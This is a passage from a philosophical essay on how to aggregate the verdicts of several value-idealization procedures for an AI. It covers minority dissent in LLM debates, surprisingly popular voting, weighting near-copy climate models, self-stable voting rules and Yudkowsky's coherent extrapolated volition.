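Other researchers have looked for signs during a debate that the minority is correct. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions with known answers. The models split two to one on 686 of them, and the minority was right in 175 of those splits, or about a quarter. A majority vote is still the better choice, but it discards a correct answer fairly often. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, reports that researchers usually settle such debates by voting, and do so by convention rather than after comparing the alternatives.

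He and colleagues recorded 22 features of each debate, including whether the minority kept its position throughout, whether it introduced new evidence, whether it found an error in the majority's argument, and how many models changed sides without giving a substantive reason. They then trained a small statistical program to decide from these features when to overturn the majority. In about 81% of the cases where it did so, the majority was wrong and the minority was right, and the program improved accuracy on all six sets of questions. When they had another language model read the debates and decide, the results were worse than leaving every majority in place. They think this model shared the debaters' blind spots.

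A designer could reasonably look for these features in a dissenting procedure, but the program learned how to weight them from hundreds of questions with known answers, and idealization has no such questions. A designer might train a similar program on factual disputes and apply it to moral ones, assuming that correct minorities argue the same way in both. That assumption is especially doubtful for persistence, since fanatics are also persistent. New evidence and errors in the majority's case are better signs because someone can examine them directly. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) similarly concludes that when errors have a common source, checking the reasoning is better than only counting answers.

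In 2017, Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to find a correct minority without judging the arguments. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give the same answer. The method selects the answer that is *surprisingly popular*, meaning that more people choose it than the group predicted on average. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) illustrates this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because Philadelphia is the state's best-known city, and they expect most others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than its actual share, which makes the correct answer, "no", surprisingly popular.

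Suppose idealization procedures tend to approve of almost everything. Each approves a good proposal with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.7. If eight of ten approve, the odds are about three to one that the proposal is bad, because a good one would usually get more approvals. The surprisingly popular method can reach the same conclusion even if the designer doesn't know those probabilities. If each procedure makes the best prediction it can from its own verdict, approving procedures will predict about 84% approval and rejecting ones about 74%. The average prediction is 82%, more than the actual 80%, so the method rejects the proposal, as the two dissenting procedures did. If nine approve, the average prediction is about 83%, less than the actual 90%, so the method approves the proposal.

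The proof shows only that the method's probability of finding the right answer approaches one as the crowd grows, even if most people are wrong. With ten procedures, each verdict moves the actual share by ten percentage points, while the difference that decided the first case was only about two. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the method also assumes that nobody answers strategically. A procedure that rejects could predict 100% approval to make rejection look more surprising and so help it prevail.

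The method also depends on good predictions. People with eccentric views usually know that most others disagree, so a dissenter's own prediction is not a sign of insight. The method avoids siding with eccentrics because everyone else also expects a few of them. If the nine procedures are so alike that each predicts complete agreement, their average prediction will exceed the actual approval and the method will side with any lone dissenter, however mistaken. The method seems better suited to procedures that can predict how other forms of reflection would turn out. For example, a woman who had read the monks first might be asked what she would think if she had begun with the economists. Her answer could show whether she understood the disagreement or was only unaware of it.

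### Moral minorities in the past

People who want to protect lone dissent often point to moral minorities who turned out to be right. In 1738, Quakers in Philadelphia disowned Benjamin Lay, who had attacked fellow members for owning slaves. By 1776, they had forbidden members to own slaves. Around 1785, Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men but did not publish it. Most people who have considered these questions now agree with both men, but a rule that discarded unusual moral views would have discarded theirs.

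Such cases can overstate how often dissenters are right, because people remember the minorities whose views later won. Suppose that out of 1,000 lone moral dissenters, ten were right, and that historians wrote about all ten of them but only five of the 990 who were wrong. Two thirds of the dissenters in the history books would then have been right, compared with 1% of all the dissenters. History has many candidates for the 990, such as the Skoptsy, a Russian sect whose members practised castration as a way to salvation in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The test of who was right is also partly circular, since it relies on what most people believe now. A minority whose correct view never caught on would not be counted among the successes.

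Lay's opponents were not idealized either. Many of them profited from slavery, and few had heard enslaved people describe their lives at length. An idealization procedure that gave them this knowledge and made them less partial to their own interests might well have changed their minds. A majority view that survives such a process deserves more trust than the majority view of eighteenth-century merchants. But if all ten procedures began with the same slave owner and none gave much attention to the people he owned, they could all preserve his mistaken belief that slavery was acceptable.

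Lay's case is also hard to use in defense of a veto, because he wanted to change an existing practice and a veto protects only the default. A veto would not have helped him while he was alone, and once most people agreed with him, it would have let a single defender of slavery prevent its abolition. So historical minorities give a reason to examine unusual arguments carefully, but they don't show that a lone rejection should block a proposal.

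### Dissent without an independent truth

On the constitutive reading, saying that a procedure approves good proposals 80% of the time makes sense only if the procedure is a short simulation and "good" means what the longer reflection would endorse. If the ten procedures constitute what a person should value, it is less clear what a wrongful override could be. Sasahara and colleagues restrict their analysis to questions with a true answer, and warn that treating a contested issue as settled can hide legitimate disagreement.

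Following the nine procedures may carry a risk even if there is no truth for them to find. One might think otherwise, because they will probably find the truth if there is one, and ignoring the tenth can't be a mistake if there isn't. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, has replied to a similar argument for deferring to reflection in general. According to that argument, someone who trusts her present convictions misses out if different ways of reflecting would converge, and if they wouldn't, she has nothing to lose by reflecting because all outcomes are equally good. Gloor thinks this holds only for people whose values are still unsettled. If someone has firm convictions, reflection might take away a commitment that matters a great deal to her, which would be a loss from her point of view whether or not there is an independent truth about value.

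Suppose a woman is sure that she must look after her disabled brother. Under nine procedures, she comes to regard family ties as unimportant and approves a plan to give all her money to strangers. Under the tenth, she keeps her commitment and rejects the plan. Overriding the tenth would sacrifice something she firmly cares about, even though nobody can say that it reveals a truth the others miss. If she had been unsure how much she owed her brother, she might have lost nothing by the same override. And if nine procedures preserved her commitment and the tenth dissolved it, Gloor's point would give her no reason to let the tenth block a plan to help him.

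This makes the strength of a dissent depend on the person's present values instead of on how unusual the verdict is. Gloor suggests that the person could work out her open questions without risking her firm convictions by using conservative reflection, which she is fairly confident won't change her drastically. A designer could do something similar by requiring more agreement for proposals that violate a firm conviction than for those that settle an open question. The gain and loss in the earlier formula would then be measured by the person's own standards, but the odds would no longer have a meaning.

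However, reflection then becomes less able to correct her. Gloor sets aside convictions that rest on easily identifiable mistakes, such as a false belief about the facts, but a conviction can be firm and terrible without resting on one. A slave owner who understood exactly what he was doing, and was certain of his right to do it, would also lose something he cared about if nine procedures turned him against slavery. Gloor's reply explains why the slave owner would count this as a loss, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to spare him that loss.

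## Do the rules only move the arbitrariness?

Combining idealization procedures was meant to avoid picking one without a good reason. But each way of relaxing unanimity replaces the choice of procedure with another choice, such as the threshold, the weights or the measure of distance. A critic can say that the designer has no better reason for these choices than she had for choosing a procedure, and that she would have had less to explain if she had drawn one procedure by lot.

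She could leave the choice to a further procedure, such as a thousand years of reflection on voting rules. But there are many ways to reflect on voting rules, and they may lead to different bars. To combine the results she needs a rule, which is what she was looking for. More checking doesn't end the regress either. If ten copies of her approve the bar after a thousand years, a hundred copies might find a mistake after a million, so she has to pick another number to decide when to stop.

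Or she could use the bar she prefers now. That gives her present taste in rules authority over everything else she cares about, and it doesn't help if she is torn between two bars. She may also be happy with a bar only until she sees that it would make her give up something she loves.

### Counting near-copies

The result of a rule that counts procedures also depends on how the designer divides them up. Suppose the dissenting procedure in the ten-procedure example is a debate, and she lists three versions of it that differ only in how long each speaker may talk. If all three reject the proposal, its support falls from 90% to 75%, below an 80% threshold, although she has learned almost nothing new.

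| How the designer counts | Approve | Reject | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original list | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Dissenting procedure split into three | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Each approving procedure split into two | 18 | 1 | 95% |
| All approving procedures treated as one | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Averages have the same problem. The average falls from 3 to about 0.8 when there are three scores of −10 instead of one, and to zero when there are four. Unanimity gives the same result in every row.

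No way of counting procedures is obviously neutral. A designer can vary the length of reflection by a year or the reading list by a book, so she can turn one procedure into as many as she likes. She could divide a procedure's weight among its variants, so that splitting the dissenting procedure would leave support at 90%. But then she has to decide how alike two procedures must be to share a weight.

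### Equal votes for climate models

Climate scientists have faced this problem in forecasting. Research groups run the same experiments on many models, and the usual practice was to weight each model equally. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) argue against this in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*. Many models share ideas or large pieces of code, so some forecasts nearly duplicate others. Some models also fit the present climate badly. A few show almost no Arctic sea ice in September today, while others show more in 2100 than there is now.

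Their scheme gives model *i* the weight

*wᵢ* = exp(−*Dᵢ*²/*σ_D*²) / (1 + Σ exp(−*Sᵢⱼ*²/*σ_S*²)),

where the sum runs over all the other models *j*, and the weights are then scaled to add up to one. *Dᵢ* is the model's distance from observations, so the top of the fraction shrinks as the fit gets worse. *Sᵢⱼ* is the distance between models *i* and *j*, and the bottom of the fraction is roughly the number of models that resemble model *i*, including itself. Two identical models with no other close neighbours therefore get half a vote each. The constants *σ_D* and *σ_S* determine how fast weight falls with a poor fit and how close two models must be to count as near-copies.

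For idealization procedures, suppose the designer sets the top of the fraction to 1, since she has no observations. If the nine approving procedures are far from everything else and from one another, support for the proposal depends on how far apart the three versions of the dissenting one are:

| Distance between the three versions | Support for the proposal |
|---|---|
| 0 (identical) | 90% |
| *σ_S* | 84% |
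| 1.34 × *σ_S* | 80% |
| 2 × *σ_S* | 76% |

The formula solves the problem of exact copies, but for near-copies, the designer's choice of *σ_S* can decide whether the proposal passes an 80% bar. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge that any weighting scheme involves important subjective choices, including the measure of distance.

They compare models by their output and point out that two independent models may become similar because both are approaching reality. The scheme would then penalize them unfairly. They don't think this matters much for their models, which are typically much further from the observations than duplicates are from each other.

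It could matter a lot for idealization. Suppose the designer measures similarity by the scores for the proposal and sets *σ_S* at 2 points. The nine approving scores lie between 2 and 6, so the formula treats those procedures largely as copies of one another. Together they get about 63% of the weight and the dissenting procedure gets 37%, which lowers the weighted average from 3 to about −1. Trimming removes the most isolated verdict, but this scheme gives it the most weight, whether the isolation comes from independent insight or a fault. The designer could avoid this by comparing how the procedures work instead of their scores, but she would then have to decide whether two procedures with the same reading list are more alike than two with the same debate format.

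Climate scientists can also check their weights in a way she can't, because they weight models partly by how well the models match measurements of ice and temperature. Under moderate emissions, the weighted models point to a nearly ice-free Arctic in September by 2100, with a very likely range of zero to about 4 million square kilometres of ice. The unweighted range is too wide to settle the question.

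Knutti and colleagues also test the method by treating each model in turn as the real world and using a weighted combination of the others to predict its future. A designer could do the same with the ten procedures in the example, leaving out each in turn and checking whether an 80% bar applied to the other nine gives the verdict of the one left out. It does so nine times out of ten, failing only when she leaves out the dissenting procedure. But this shows only that most of the procedures agree, and a rule that reproduces a mistake they all share would also pass.

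### Verdicts that hold over a range of settings

A designer who can't justify one exact number could act only when the result is the same for every reasonable number. For the ten-procedure example, the proposal passes under these settings:

| Rule | Dissenting score −10 | Dissenting score −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority bar | Any bar up to 90% | Any bar up to 90% |
| Trimmed mean | Any amount of trimming, or none | At least one score dropped at each end |
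| Weighted average | Dissenting weight below about 31% | Dissenting weight below about 4.3% |
| 80% bar with a severity veto | Veto threshold of 10 points or more | Veto threshold of 100 points or more |

The original proposal passes easily, so someone who prefers a 70% bar and someone who prefers to drop the two highest and two lowest scores can both accept it without settling their dispute. In the severe variant, the proposal fails under the plain average but passes under every trimmed mean, so the designer has to choose between plain and trimmed averaging or keep the default.

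Robustness of this kind reduces arbitrariness in the easy cases, but the designer still has to choose the range. If the range runs from 60% to 90%, a proposal that passes the 90% bar passes all the lower ones, so only the top of the range matters. If she extends it to 95%, the rule for ten procedures becomes unanimity. The rule also becomes unanimity if she varies the weights and includes settings that put all the weight on any single procedure, since the proposal then has to satisfy each procedure separately.

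Requiring every setting to agree is therefore the unanimity rule again, with settings in place of procedures, and one eccentric setting can block everything. The designer could relax this too, by requiring the proposal to pass under at least 80% of the settings she tries, but then the result depends on how she spaces them. Suppose that in the severe variant she tries many weights for the dissenting procedure between 0.1% and 10%. If she spaces them evenly, the average is positive for about 42% of them, and the proposal fails. If she makes each weight a fixed multiple of the one before, the average is positive for about 81%, and the proposal passes.

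### Numbers from costs

The reply that best justifies a particular bar derives it from the losses that mistakes would cause. In the earlier model of ten independent procedures, a bar of eight is best whenever the loss from accepting a bad proposal is between 22 and 209 times the gain from accepting a good one. People whose estimates of this ratio differ by a factor of nine may therefore still agree on the bar.

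Some arbitrariness moves into the inputs. The designer still has to guess how reliable the procedures are and how much they have in common. She also has to compare harms, which is something the procedures disagree about. On a proposal about farming, one procedure may give great weight to animals and so imply that a wrongful override is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, while another implies that the two are equally bad. In the same model, the first ratio requires nine approvals and the second requires six. If she uses her own ratio, she relies on the present values that idealization was supposed to improve.

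On the instrument reading, this is still progress, because she can discuss the ratio and the reliabilities separately, and new information about either can change the bar.

### Rules that would choose themselves

One way to stop the regress is to look for a rule that would survive a vote on itself. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson 2004) studies societies that vote on their own voting rules, and calls a rule *self-stable* if no rival can win the votes that the existing rule requires to replace it. In the model, people choose a vote threshold before they know which proposals will come up. Each person knows only how likely she is to favour change, and wants a threshold that will usually give her the outcome she prefers.

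In one of their examples, four of ten voters each have a 1% chance of favouring any given change, and the other six each have a 99% chance. The four most prefer a threshold of eight votes, and the six most prefer four. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable. Unanimity is not, because all ten voters prefer a threshold of eight. Even the four cautious voters prefer it, because when eight people want a change, each of the four is slightly more likely than not to be among them.

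For idealization, the designer would count each procedure as supporting the bar that most often produces that procedure's verdict. If the procedures are divided like these voters, the test cuts ten possible bars to two, and nobody has to pick a number from outside.

Other groups do less well because they have several self-stable bars or none. In another of Barberà and Jackson's examples, sixteen voters have four, at 6, 12, 13 and 14 votes. In a third, five voters have none. Two of them can raise the bar from two votes to three, and then three can lower it again. Barberà and Jackson also show that deciding ordinary questions by majority, and allowing changes to that rule only by unanimity, is always stable. But this stability comes largely from making the rule hard to change. If the ten voters in the first example could change their bar only by unanimity, any bar from four to eight would be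 stable.

A strict rule may not protect anyone if it is easy to amend. Barberà and Jackson describe how California required two thirds of voters to approve certain taxes and bonds for schools, but let a simple majority change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4% of voters lowered it to 55%. If a majority of procedures could lower a 90% bar, a lone dissenter would likewise have little protection. A designer could add a rule for changing the amendment rule, but then she would need another rule for changing that one.

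Self-stability rules out some bars, but it gives no reason to trust the ones that remain. Even a unique self-stable rule might not be a good one, and Barberà and Jackson say they are looking for the rules that last, not the best ones. Self-approval is also easy to get. A course of brainwashing that made a woman want only paperclips could leave her convinced that it had opened her eyes. Similarly, a rule that always copies one procedure will select itself whenever that procedure's output supports copying it.

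Yudkowsky discusses the same regress in his essay on coherent extrapolated volition. Someone has to write the first method of extrapolation before an AI can work out which method people would want. He thinks the method can improve in steps but can't be defined in terms of itself. A person can't define wisdom by asking how she would define it if she were wiser, because she would need a definition to begin. But she can ask how she would define it if she knew more, then ask the resulting self for a better definition, and continue until the answers stop changing.

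A designer could start at some bar, let the procedures vote under it on a replacement, and repeat under the new bar. If the procedures voted like the sixteen voters, she would stay at six or twelve, whichever she started with. If they voted like the five voters, she might keep changing the bar forever.

Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could estimate what humane philosophers would think of the possible starting methods, and of the stable methods they lead to, and look for one that clearly stands out as best. If several endpoints are each best by their own standards, he doesn't mind which one people reach, provided it is a good place to live. He accepts that the programmers' choice may affect humanity's future enormously, and that leaving decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

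His tolerance makes the exact choice of starting rule less important, but only if all the endpoints are good enough, and someone has to judge that. This tolerance fits the constitutive reading better than the instrument reading, because on the instrument reading even a pleasant endpoint could rest on a serious moral mistake.

### Ruling out the worst rules

People who can't agree on the best voting rule may still agree to reject one that leaves everyone worse off. A designer can similarly exclude some rules before choosing among the rest. For example, Barberà and Jackson point out that with a bar below one half, two equal halves of a society could overturn each other's choices forever, so such bars are unsuitable for reversible decisions. She can also exclude bars that can produce contradictions. If the largest set of claims that conflict only when taken together has five members, the bar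 for ten procedures must be at least nine.

This reduces arbitrariness, since nobody has to invent a number to see what is wrong with accepting a contradiction. In that case only two bars are left, nine and ten. But the reasons for rejecting rules can conflict. If the designer drops only List and colleagues' condition that every procedure can make a difference, the remaining rules all require unanimity within some fixed group, so each member of that group has a veto. If she also insists that no procedure may block a claim alone, no rule is left. She then has to give up at least one requirement, and the procedures may give different answers about which.

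### A bar without an exact value

The designer could also accept that the right threshold is vague, like the word "bald". A claim endorsed by 98% of procedures might clearly have enough support, and one endorsed by 55% too little, even if nobody can say exactly where the threshold is.

List and colleagues contrast supervaluationism with the *epistemic theory* of vagueness, which Timothy Williamson defends. On this theory, there is an exact line between bald and not bald, but we may be unable to know where it is. Something similar could be true of the bar on the instrument reading. If the procedures have definite reliabilities and mistakes are bad to definite degrees, then some bar is best, even if nobody can work out which. On the constitutive reading, it is hard to see what could make 83% the right bar and 82% wrong.

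An AI still needs an exact instruction. The law often draws exact lines through vague matters, and few people object to a voting age of 18 merely because it could have been a month higher. Vagueness is a good excuse for an arbitrary line there because mistakes near the line are small. Someone who turns 18 the day after an election loses only one vote. But a proposal that just passes or just fails an AI's threshold could affect everyone, so vagueness is a poor excuse for setting that threshold arbitrarily.

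It also matters whose values are at stake. A woman choosing an agreement threshold for her own idealized selves could treat the choice as a commitment, like a vow, rather than a guess at a fact. On the constitutive reading, that commitment might be part of what makes the resulting values hers. A designer who chooses a threshold for everyone can't justify it to them this way.

The designer can at least choose impartially. Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give terrorists who were building a powerful AI and honestly wanted to avoid a moral mistake, then tries to follow it himself. By the same test, a designer shouldn't choose an 80% bar to let her favourite proposal through unless she would also recommend that bar to people whose favourite proposals she hates. Many bars could pass, so the test makes the choice fairer but no less arbitrary. Yudkowsky jokes that he would roll thirteen dice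 and auction them on eBay to choose settings that nobody has a reason to care about, such as the AI program's random seeds.

### How much is left to the designer

Yudkowsky also measures, in bits, how much influence programmers have when they look for a method that works. If the first method fails, he would let them try others, up to about three in total. Choosing among three gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Going through sixteen, which he strongly discourages, would give them 4 bits. Picking the method that suited them best would be gerrymandering. He would allow an automatic search among a few plausible methods if it looked only for coherent results, stopped at one that was good enough, and had a human judge check the outcome.

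By this measure, some rules leave a designer much more room than others. Choosing a bar from six to ten out of ten gives her five options, or about 2.3 bits. The ELECTRE method, with 41 numbers for ten procedures, could give her up to 41 bits even if each number had only two plausible values. Many of those settings would lead to the same decisions, so this overstates her influence. Still, with so many numbers to adjust, she could more easily get the results she wants, and others would find it harder to notice.

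Under unanimity, the designer's influence comes from the list of procedures. If there are ten candidates and she may admit or exclude each one, she has up to 10 bits, four times as much as the choice of a bar gives her. A bar adds its own bits to these, but it also makes the list less important. Suppose she has admitted only the nine approving procedures, and other people then propose more:

| Procedures added, all rejecting the proposal | Unanimity | 90% bar | 80% bar |
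|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 1 | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |
| 3 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Under unanimity, the result depends entirely on whether the first of these procedures belongs on the list. If the case for admitting it is weak but the designer can't find a definite fault, her decision is as arbitrary as choosing between an 80% bar and an 85% one. With an 80% bar, she can be wrong about two such procedures without changing the result. But if the three procedures are near-copies of one another, she again has to decide how many of them to count.
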